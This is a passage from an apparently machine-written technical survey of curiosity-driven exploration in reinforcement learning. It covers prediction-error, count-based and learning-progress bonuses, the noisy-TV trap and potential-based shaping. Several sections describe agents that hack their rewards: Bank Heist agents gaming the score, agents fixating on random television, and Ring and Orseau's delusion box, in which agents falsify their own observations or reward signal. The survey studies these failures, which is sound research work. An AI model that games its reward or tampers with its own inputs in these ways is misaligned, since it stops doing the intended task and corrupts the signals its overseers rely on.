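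However, variance differs from information. When the disagreement is small compared with the noise, the information gain is roughly proportional to the variance between the models divided by the variance of the noise. The ensemble reward leaves out this division, so it rewards a disagreement about a very noisy quantity, which would take many observations to settle, as much as one that a single observation would settle. Five networks of the same design can also make the same wrong prediction about a place the agent has never visited, and then the ensemble reward gives the agent no reason to go there.

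The formula for the ensemble reward does not contain the next state s′, so the agent can calculate the reward of an action before taking it. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this to train the policy by differentiating the reward instead of by trial and error, though only over short horizons. They ran the method on a real robot arm, which learned to interact with objects without any outside reward. On ordinary Atari games, also without outside reward, the ensemble reward did as well as or slightly better than other curiosity rewards in most cases.

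### Counting visits and measuring progress

The oldest exploration bonuses are based on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. If it has tried action a in state s N times, its uncertainty about the result shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a bonus of β/√N, with β setting its size, is largest where the agent is most uncertain. This fails when the states are images, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count is zero.

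Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, recover a count from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to image x, and ρ′ the probability it would give to x after seeing x once more. If the model worked by counting, ρ would equal N/n, for N sightings among n images, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

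N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, since the model had little left to learn about that image. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new image, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 99. New images that resemble familiar ones also get a pseudo-count above zero, whereas their exact count would be zero.

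Bellemare and colleagues linked count bonuses to the ideal agents by proving a bound on information gain. For a Bayesian mixture of density models that all assign an image a higher probability after training on it, the information gain from an image is at most the prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ. The prediction gain is in turn at most both 1/N̂ and 1/√N̂, so a count bonus of this kind encourages at least as much exploration as information gain would. But this information is about how often each image appears. A density model ignores the order of events, so an agent could become familiar with every screen of a game without learning which action leads from one to another.

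Pseudo-counts became known through their results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to cross rooms full of deadly traps to find rare rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With a pseudo-count bonus added to the game's score, an agent learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The 2017 follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, computes pseudo-counts directly from the prediction gain and notes that similar quantities are used elsewhere to measure learning progress.

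Learning progress is the fall in the agent's error on some event A after a new piece of experience:

r = e_n(A) − e_{n+1}(A)

This difference is exactly the prediction gain if the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to A, and the new experience is A itself. Learning progress thus approximates information gain using the agent's errors. It removes the reward for events that stay unpredictable, as Schmidhuber intended in 1991. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits Oudeyer and colleagues (2007) with an agent that looks for states where it expects its squared error to fall.

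Progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the error on some event varies by 0.1 from one trial to the next and improves by 0.001 per trial. The agent would have to average about 10,000 trials before the noise was as small as the improvement. *Subjective functions* names noisy errors in sensory space as the main challenge for this approach. It describes a family of agents that avoid the problem by measuring progress in competence. One version rewards the size of the gap between the outcome the agent expected and the outcome it got. As a side effect, the agent will also pursue goals that turn out worse than expected.

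### Rewarding the error itself

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, judged that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they went back to rewarding prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. An agent that predicts every pixel will never stop earning reward for watching leaves in a breeze, because their movement is so hard to predict. They wanted the agent to predict only things it can control and things that can affect it, such as another vehicle.

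Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module turns each state s into a list of features φ(s). An inverse model looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) and tries to identify the action that came between them. Training on this task preserves details that help to identify the action and gives no credit for details such as the leaves. A forward model then predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action, and the reward is its error:

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

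where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η a scaling factor. The inverse model, the forward model and the policy all train together on the agent's experience.

This reward approximates the utility of the Shannon agent. If the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, the negative log probability of the outcome equals the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. A prediction-error agent is therefore entropy-seeking, and its features determine which kinds of entropy it can detect. The features can also leave out too much. For example, a network can infer the driver's steering from how the view moves without representing an oncoming car, which is the kind of thing Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep.

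In a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, the agent received a single outside reward for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, a standard agent never found it, while agents with the curiosity bonus always learned to. From 350 steps away, they learned to find it in two thirds of the runs. Pathak and colleagues also compared their results with published results for VIME, which averaged 46 percent of the maximum score in the 270-step task. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses.

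Pathak and colleagues then removed the outside reward. In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for prediction error crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It got no further because a pit at 38 percent of the level requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent trained on the first level also covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training. When it trained there on curiosity alone, it reached a section it couldn't pass. The parts before that section became predictable, and the reward fell almost to zero. The policy degenerated, and the average distance dropped to 98. They compare this to boredom. Yuan counts vanishing rewards as a drawback of both prediction-error and novelty bonuses. By the time the bonus vanishes, it has already helped an agent with an outside task to explore, but an agent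 with no other reward is left without guidance.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the question that the agent has to answer. A target network f receives random weights and never changes, and a predictor network f̂ trains to reproduce its output on the observations x that the agent meets:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The correct output depends only on the observation, so randomness in what happens next can't keep the prediction error high. The predictor does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on new ones, so the reward behaves much like a pseudo-count. Burda and colleagues also relate the reward to an ensemble's uncertainty, though about an artificial task whose correct output is always zero. The reward can therefore show whether the agent has seen similar observations before, but not whether it understands what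 its actions do there.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names two serious drawbacks of random network distillation. The method depends on how the designer initialises the random network, and the reward disappears over time as the predictor adapts. A predictor that generalised perfectly would match the random network even on unseen observations, leaving the agent with no reward for novelty. Burda and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not generalise that far. They cite a small test with images of handwritten digits, in which the predictor's error on a rare digit fell only as it saw more examples of that digit.

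With no outside reward, their agent regularly found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and in one run it found 21. In their main experiments, they added the bonus to the game score. The table shows average final scores in four games.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network bonus | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | 3,906 |
| Prediction-error bonus | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 3,371 |
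| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 3,426 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 3,351 |

The bonus helped greatly in the first three games and little in Gravitar. In Pitfall!, which is not in the table, none of the agents found any positive reward. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent explored only the results of short-term choices. To finish the first level, it has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier brings immediate reward. It rarely found this strategy.

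### Fifty-four environments without a task

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic test of how far an agent can get on prediction error alone. It covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. Except in the mazes and a side experiment, the agents received no outside reward. Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, an agent given one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity.

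The researchers first compared what the agents should predict. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment. Features from an inverse model and features from a network with fixed random weights both worked well. Over most of the training, agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in about 71 percent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in about 67 percent. The main text of the study rounds these figures up to 75 and 70 percent. Random features never change, which makes the reward steadier. In Mario, though, inverse-model features carried over better to a level with a different colour scheme.

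These percentages use a low standard of comparison, since a random agent plays most games very badly. In a few games, such as Breakout, the curious agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the score. In others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play.

The most striking result was in Mario, where the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The 2017 agent had stopped in the first level. Both agents had the same kind of reward, but the newer one had a better learning algorithm, much longer training, and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel (128 copies did much worse). The 2017 agent's apparent limits were therefore partly due to how it was trained rather than to curiosity itself.

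Many of the agents also learned to avoid dying, although nothing rewarded them for staying alive. When a game ends, the player returns to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of missing bricks gets more complicated the longer a life lasts, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. Burda and colleagues conclude that such an agent treats death as just another transition and avoids it only if it is boring. In their paper on random networks, they add that a game over is bad for the agent mainly because it has to play through known parts again. But once the agent in that paper had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest it did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience.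 These observations bear on whether a drive to learn amounts to a drive to survive, but "death" in these games is only a reset.

Curious agents do not always learn to win the games they play. When one agent played Pong against the computer, its score levelled off while its games grew longer, because it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. Burda and colleagues then let curiosity control both paddles. Neither side had a reason to win, and a point would end the rally and restart play from a familiar position. The rallies became so long that they exceeded a limit of the Atari emulator, which began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to actions.

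Burda and colleagues attribute the high scores to game design. Designers want to hold a player's attention, so they arrange challenges in a sequence and show new scenery after each success. An agent that looks for novelty therefore earns points along the way. This explanation fits Mario, where the only way to see more is to get further, and it fits the failures in games where the score has little to do with novelty. The study can't confirm it because there was no comparison group of games that weren't designed to be interesting. Either way, a good score in such games is weak evidence that curiosity would lead to useful behaviour in an environment without a designer.

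Experiments that combined curiosity with outside rewards indicate that the outside rewards made the agents more useful. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. A television that the agent could switch to random channels drastically slowed this learning. In five Atari games with rare rewards, the curiosity bonus improved the average score in four, but with three runs per game, Burda and colleagues did not consider the differences large.

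### Work since 2018

Later work has repaired some weaknesses of these rewards and clarified how a bonus differs from a goal. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats intrinsic rewards as signals that correct an agent's mistaken estimates of value. Rewards for prediction error, information gain or rarely visited states approximate the value of information, and they mislead the agent when novelty is a poor guide to useful information.

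Their remedy is a bonus that cancels itself out in the long run. The designer chooses a potential Φ(h), a number that describes how valuable the history h is, for instance because of how much the agent has explored. At each step the agent receives

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where h′ is the history after the step and γ is the factor that reduces later rewards. If Φ is the number of different places visited, γ is 0.99 and the agent has seen ten places, then finding an eleventh earns 0.89, and a step that finds nothing costs 0.1. Over a whole lifetime, each term of the form γΦ cancels against the next step's −Φ, discounted by the same factor. As long as the potential is bounded, the total is −Φ of the starting history, whatever the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which way of learning is best for the outside task. They also show how to convert the prediction-error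 reward of 2017 into this form. The same cancellation means that the bonus can't replace a task. If it were the only reward, every policy would earn the same total and a perfect planner would have no preference between them.

Learning progress has also become more practical. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses two networks to monitor how much the agent's predictions improve and rewards that improvement. In tests with several kinds of random events, the method explored more efficiently than rewards for prediction error or novelty. Learning progress supplemented an outside reward in some tests and was the only reward in others. These results weaken the 2017 objection that no feasible method exists, at least for simulated environments. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the random network bonus, which can be inconsistent from one observation to another. Its target network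 produces a probability distribution instead of a fixed answer, and the predictor trains on samples from it. This allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks, assuming that the distributions for different states are independent. Similar states may break this assumption, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

Robotics researchers now often use curiosity to train a world model, a network that learns to simulate the environment in a compressed internal form. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies this to autonomous driving. Before the agent gets any driving task, it explores with ensemble disagreement as its only reward. Several small networks predict the world model's next internal state, and the reward is the average variance of their predictions. The networks learn from the world model but cannot alter it, so their disagreement reflects missing knowledge rather than changes they made to the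 model. *InDRiVE* also implements the 2017 prediction-error reward and the random network bonus with the same world model, stored data and training budget. This isolates the effect of the reward, which the comparison between VIME and the curiosity module in the Doom maze could not do.

For language models, a curiosity reward would have to supplement an outside reward. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, the outside reward may come only at the end of a long answer, as it does for the vest at the end of the Doom maze, so a bonus for exploring could help. Counting how often each exact answer has appeared is useless, because two long answers are almost never identical. Rewarding improbable text is also a problem, because such text is very easy to produce. If entropy were the only reward, a model could do no better than choose each word fragment at random.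 With a vocabulary of 50,000, this would generate 15.6 bits of entropy per fragment, the most that any policy could, but the text would be gibberish. A bonus for disagreement between several estimates of whether an unfinished solution will succeed would be closer to information gain, because random text would get no bonus if every estimate gave it no chance of success.

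## Why do curious agents get stuck on random noise, and what prevents it?

An agent rewarded for prediction error should lose interest in anything that its model predicts well. Noise prevents this because part of the error never goes away. Suppose a screen shows a new roll of a fair die each time the agent looks at it. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 3.5, and that error is 35/12, or about 2.92. An agent with a perfect model of the die therefore still gets an average reward of about 2.92 per look. A nearby corridor contains nothing random, and its error starts at 10 and halves with every visit. The first two visits give more reward than a look at the die, and the third gives less. The corridor's total reward can never exceed 20, however often the agent visits, so an agent that keeps looking at the die eventually collects more.

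Burda and colleagues show more generally that if the reward is the negative log probability of what happens next, the average reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition. The agent therefore seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy. They add that errors can also persist without true randomness if the learning algorithm is weak, the network is too simple for the pattern, or part of the environment is hidden.

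*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) splits the expected squared error in the standard way into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the outcome, bias is the model's systematic error, and variance is the error from having seen too little data. A curious agent should seek variance, because more experience removes it, but the agent observes only the total error.

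The source of the noise matters too. A faulty camera adds noise whatever the agent does, while a randomly moving object adds noise only when the agent can see it. Noise that the agent can switch on itself has caused the most trouble.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not notice the problem in their game experiments, so they modified their nine-room maze to produce it. The only outside reward lay in the room furthest from the start, and the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. They tested the agent in the maze without a television, and in a version with a television and an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They ran both versions with features from an inverse model and with fixed random features.

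The drastic slowdown occurred with both kinds of features, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. In the only condition with a television, the agent held the remote control, so the experiment cannot separate the attraction of random pictures from that of producing them on demand. The goal also gave these agents a reason to leave the television, which a purely curious agent would not have had.

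Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a trap of this kind in an ordinary Atari game. In Bank Heist, the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves a maze and enters again, the banks reappear in random places. The car can also drop dynamite, which explodes at times the agent cannot predict. In published videos, a curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which raised the agent's score. The researchers measured how much of the maze the car covered and found that coverage fell sharply as the score rose, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

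### Changing what the agent predicts

The 2017 curiosity module predicts only features that help identify the agent's own action. This can filter out leaves moving in the wind, but not a television that the agent controls with a remote. A change in the picture is the clearest sign that the agent pressed the button, so training the features to identify actions favors keeping information about the picture.

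Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, without outside reward. They added an action that replaced the next frame with random images from a standard photo collection. Agents with inverse-model features explored well in the normal games but badly once they had the extra action.

With random network distillation, the reward depends only on how familiar the current picture is, so a television with 30 channels stops giving reward once the agent has seen each channel often enough. But the reward stays high if the television shows endless static, because the pictures never repeat and the predictor generalises too poorly to cover them all. A frame of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible versions, a number with about 17,000 digits.

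The photograph action also trapped agents that used random network distillation. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports the same failure in a small grid world, where each visit to a noisy cell showed the predictor a new random pattern of pixels. Lidayan and colleagues describe an "infinite TV" with unlimited unique channels, none of them useful, which defeats bonuses based on visit counts for the same reason.

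### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues leave the prediction target alone and try to remove the noise from the error. Their network has two outputs, a forecast ŝ′ of the next state and an estimate σ̂² of how much the outcome will vary around that forecast. The reward, averaged over all the numbers that describe the state, is

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − η · σ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For the die, a well-trained network gives a forecast of 3.5 and a variance of 2.92. With η at 1, a roll of 6 earns 3.33 and a roll of 3 earns −2.67, and the average over all rolls is zero.

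The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The usual squared error stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the corrected reward became equal for both kinds of pair. In mazes of four and six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. This noise greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected the agent with the correction.

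In Mario and Space Invaders, the corrected agent far outperformed all the others when the photograph action was available. Without that action, it did worse than agents with inverse-model features or a random network bonus, because it predicted raw pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2 in these games. At that setting, an agent with a perfect model of the die would earn −2.92 per look on average, so the agents in these games had a reason to avoid noise as well as ignore it.

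The variance estimate is the weak point. Training pushes σ̂² towards the average squared error, whatever its cause, so a regular pattern that the network has not learned yet can be counted as noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method will cleanly separate noise from learnable patterns, and that its estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, where an exploring agent goes. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues that such methods need huge amounts of data before they filter noise reliably, so noise dominates early exploration. An unfamiliar source of noise can keep attracting the agent until the network has learned how variable it is.

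### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2022) starts with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on six and loses. The player could not have predicted this, but someone who knows the rules can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, which made the loss certain, while someone who does not know the rules cannot explain the loss even afterwards. Jarrett and colleagues therefore reward an agent for outcomes it cannot explain in hindsight.

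After each step, one network looks at the state x, the action a and the next state x′, and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable. A second network tries to reconstruct x′ from x, a and z. The reward is on average

r = (1/λ) · ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

where f is the reconstruction and λ balances the two terms. The second term is there to stop the first network from cheating. If z simply copied x′, the reconstruction would always be perfect and the agent would never earn anything. But such a copy would also contain the predictable part of the outcome, which depends on the state and action, and this would make the second term large. A die roll depends on neither, so z can contain the whole roll and both terms can fall to zero.

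Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error agent that learns its own features, and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. They tested both agents and random network distillation in a maze with four markers behind four obstacles. The agents saw only the 5-by-5 area around them and had no outside reward.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | BYOL-Hindsight |
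|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four markers | Reached all four, then lost interest | Reached all four |
| Obstacles moved at random | Got little further than two markers | Explored the whole maze | Explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels over a quarter of frames | Did worse than with moving obstacles | Did worse than with moving obstacles | Did as well, after a slightly longer start |
| Random pixels whenever the agent chose to do nothing | Chose to do nothing endlessly | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

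Random network distillation worked despite noise from the obstacles, but not when the agent could produce noise on demand. Jarrett and colleagues explain that when noise appears on a quarter of frames, the agent is sure to see the real maze the rest of the time. When the agent controls the noise, it can stop seeing the maze altogether.

Another test used Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With no outside reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the correction did not hurt performance when there was no noise. On the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, BYOL-Hindsight did better in the large majority, but with only one run per game.

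The Bank Heist result is harder to interpret. BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore there, and Jarrett and colleagues used the score as a measure of exploration. But in the same game, Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that their corrected agent covered more of the maze and scored less, so a higher score doesn't establish that BYOL-Hindsight explored more.

BYOL-Hindsight did not get stuck on any of the noise in these experiments. Jarrett and colleagues also proved that, with a small enough λ, the reward is at least as large as the divergence between the world and the agent's model, and is zero when the model is optimal. But the proof assumes that the networks can represent the world and its noise exactly. Noise too complicated for them would still leave a reconstruction error, and the agent would keep earning reward for it.

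### Familiar surprises and false progress

Le, Do and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Surprise* that an agent's prediction errors may follow a familiar pattern even when the agent cannot prevent them. Their program subtracts the prediction from the outcome, as usual, but keeps the whole list of differences instead of only their overall size. A memory network trained on past prediction errors then reconstructs the new one, and the reward is the reconstruction error. A shorter-term memory holds the last 128 prediction errors of the current episode, so that a repeated one brings less reward.

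In the test, the agent carried the television through a 3D maze and could watch white noise at any time. It received a reward of 1 for finding a red box. Adding the memory to random network distillation improved the average result by about 25 percent, to 0.9. An agent without any intrinsic reward achieved 0.85, more than agents using either random network distillation alone or a bonus for disagreement between several models. So most of the improvement from the memory came from undoing the harm that random network distillation had caused. Even with the memory, white noise produced higher intrinsic rewards than walls or the red box, although the difference was smaller.

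Rewarding learning progress should keep an agent from getting stuck on noise, since it makes no progress there, but whether this works depends on how the program measures progress. *Curiosity-Critic* examines a reward based on Schmidhuber's second design of 1991, which compares the error on an observation before and after one training step on it. Suppose a network moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each die roll. After a 6, the forecast rises from 3.5 to 3.75 and the squared error on that 6 falls from 6.25 to 5.06, so the agent earns 1.19. Other rolls also earn rewards, and the average is about 0.55 per roll while the forecast stays near 3.5. The agent is rewarded for adjusting to the last roll, which doesn't help the network predict the next one.

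In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, which mixed learnable and noisy cells, this reward left the agent with a worse world model than random exploration did. At step 35,000, the error was 2.348 after random exploration and 2.220 with the best of the existing rewards, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper concludes only that noise can make a one-step measure of progress misleading, not that random exploration is better in general.

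*Beyond Noisy-TVs* avoids this false progress by training a second network to predict the previous model's average error for each state and action. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's actual error on a new observation, both on a logarithmic scale. Getting better at predicting one random picture doesn't help with the next, so the difference averages close to zero once the networks have settled. Hou, An and Du, who designed the method, prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and zero when there is no gain. This lower bound still allows a large reward for a small gain, and the proof assumes normally distributed noise with a constant spread. In September 2025 they still described exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

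### Bonuses that leave the task unchanged

The repairs so far are meant to measure learning better. Lidayan and colleagues instead ask which bonuses could mislead an agent about its task even after it has learned everything. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent's situation includes both its physical position and its whole history. The value of a situation has two parts, which are what the position would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing and how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. Watching random channels may lengthen the history, but it adds nothing to the second part if the agent can't use what it saw.

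A prediction-error bonus still rewards the agent for watching the channels. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, a bonus of 2.92 per step makes watching the die forever worth 2.92/0.01, or 292. An agent that had to stop watching the die to collect a single outside reward of 100 would keep watching, even if it knew exactly how to reach the reward.

The terms of a potential-based bonus, γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), cancel over a lifetime, so it cannot have this effect on a perfect planner. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment. If a bonus favours one action over another by an amount Δ that no potential can account for, they construct a small environment in which the other action earns Δ/2 more outside reward. The bonus outweighs that difference, so the agent chooses the worse action. Plain prediction error, visit counts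 and rewards for random behaviour can all distort the best policy when added directly to the task reward, though they won't necessarily do so in a given game.

Agents that train in episodes need a further condition. The bonuses within an episode cancel except for the potential at its start and end, so a policy could still gain by finishing with a high potential. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. If a television could show endless new pictures, the number of different pictures seen would not meet this condition, because it could rise forever.

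In a test with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, a bonus for varied recent behaviour made the agent alternate between the winning lever and others. This raised its total reward but lowered the outside reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent explored more at first and then settled on the winning one. In another task, a car had to build up speed to escape a valley. A direct bonus for being far from the lowest point taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus, whereas a potential based on the furthest distance reached so far helped it get out sooner.

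Lidayan and colleagues convert the 2017 curiosity reward by splitting it into two potentials. The first is a fixed model's error at the agent's current position, which encourages the agent to visit strange places. If this error is 5 at the television and 1 in the corridor, then without discounting the agent receives 4 on arrival, nothing while it watches and −4 when it leaves. The second is the best accuracy that the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of test transitions. Noise cannot keep raising that accuracy, so watching has no lasting benefit. The designer can replace the fixed model and the test set between episodes but not during one. Like any potential-based bonus, this one does not change which behaviour is best for an outside task, but it cannot replace that task.

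### Is watching noise a form of wireheading?

Like the rats that stimulated their own brains, an agent that presses a button for random pictures can produce reward whenever it likes, but its knowledge does not improve. Burda and colleagues similarly write that an agent which is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

The agent at the television isn't wireheading, because wireheading means tampering with the reward signal and this agent leaves the signal alone. The pictures are real, the agent's forecasts are wrong, and the program calculates the error correctly. The problem is that the designer chose error as a measure of learning. Lidayan and colleagues use the term reward hacking for behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one, which fits an agent that abandons a maze for the television. The term fits a purely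 curious agent less well, because that agent has no other reward to give up.

We can tell the two faults apart by leaving the television in place and changing the reward. In Aslanides's gridworld, the KL agent stood beside the same noisy tile as the entropy-seeking agents and ignored it, as the proof about information gain predicts. A better measure of learning was enough to remove the attraction, but it would not fix an agent that could edit the program that calculates its reward, since such an agent could raise the result under any measure. A delusion box is an intermediate case because it leaves the calculation intact but lets the agent choose the observations that go into it.

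## Does a drive to learn stop an agent from deceiving its own senses?

A robot that can reach its own camera could hold a photograph in front of the lens. What it saw from then on would depend on the photographs it chose. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this possibility into a thought experiment in 2011. They divided the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, through which every observation passes before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box to run. If the inner environment sends out the observation o′, the agent receives

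o = d(o′)

The box starts with a program that passes every observation on unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that alters the observation o′, or with one that ignores o′ and shows something else. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to it.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal agents would use the box to deceive themselves, assuming each had explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box existed. They offered "statements" backed by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could. Hibbard says in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

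### Rewards, goals and correct predictions

A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and the box can set that number to 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because it brings the full reward whenever the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), since Ring and Orseau allow that a world without a box might always pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

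P > P·r + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is two thirds when r = 0.5 and rises to about 91 percent when r = 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. These thresholds are upper bounds. With r = 0.5, an agent that also expected only 0.5 from a world without a box would switch at a probability of one half.

The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward, a single number, and can leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who can still reason and perceive the world.

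The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1, once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Its designer can define the goal only through observations, so a faked sequence of observations satisfies the definition as well as a real one. Suppose the goal is the view from a mountain top, which takes ten steps to reach on foot, and the box can produce a matching sequence in three. Using the box has a value of at least P · 2⁻³, and walking has a value of at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. Because the real route is so slow, the agent will try the box even when it thinks the box is very unlikely to exist.

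The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ w errors before it has learned its world, where w is the world's starting weight, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. For a world whose shortest program has 500 bits, that could mean about 500 errors. Once the agent is convinced it has a box, it can load a program that shows the same picture forever and make no more errors. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker both have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the real world.

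Learning and predicting are different aims, because an agent that only wants to predict well prefers observations that never change. Orseau told Muehlhauser that if someone wrongly interpreted knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures, the agent might jump into a trap where every observation was the same. It would then predict each observation correctly but would know very little.

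### Why the knowledge-seeker looks outside

The fourth agent is the entropy-seeking Square agent under another name. Its utility is minus the probability of its history, and it counts this utility only at one step, a fixed distance in the future. Ring and Orseau place it in deterministic environments.

Suppose the agent divides 20 percent of its starting weight equally among 1,000 worlds with a delusion box. While the agent writes its own observations, these worlds all produce the same observations, so it can't rule out any of them. The probability of its history never falls below 0.2, and its utility never rises above −0.2. If it looks at the inner environment instead, it can eventually rule out every world except the true one, which raises its utility to −0.0002. An agent with a long enough horizon therefore prefers to look at the inner environment.

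Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". This optimal agent is an imaginary one that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, although its utility still measures surprise relative to starting beliefs that lack this knowledge. A real learning agent doesn't have that knowledge when it plans, but Ring and Orseau expected it to approach the optimal agent over time, and in their discussion they extend the claim to it without a separate argument. Orseau's later theorem on the Square agent supports this for deterministic worlds and the horizons it covers, but it gives no bound on how long the agent may take.

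"Consistently" also allows occasional use of the box. An agent that doesn't know how the box works can learn something by trying it, so a few experiments would fit its aim. Under this argument, the agent has no reason to look at the inner environment once it has nothing left to learn from it.

Orseau argued informally to Muehlhauser that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He suspected, but wasn't certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't falsify in this way. His argument requires the agent to foresee the output of its own program and remember what it knew, so it may fail for an agent that can generate randomness or erase its memory.

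### Could the agent feed itself randomness?

An example with a single observation shows the effect of a random program. A lamp will be green under one hypothesis and red under another, and the two are equally likely. The robot's camera can register eight colours. The table compares what the three knowledge-seeking agents would get from different box programs.

| What the box shows | Shannon: entropy (bits) | Square: expected utility | KL: expected information gain (bits) |
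|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's real colour | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Green and red swapped | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Always green | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The colours swapped at random 10 percent of the time | 1 | −0.5 | 0.531 |
| One of eight colours at random | 3 | −0.125 | 0 |

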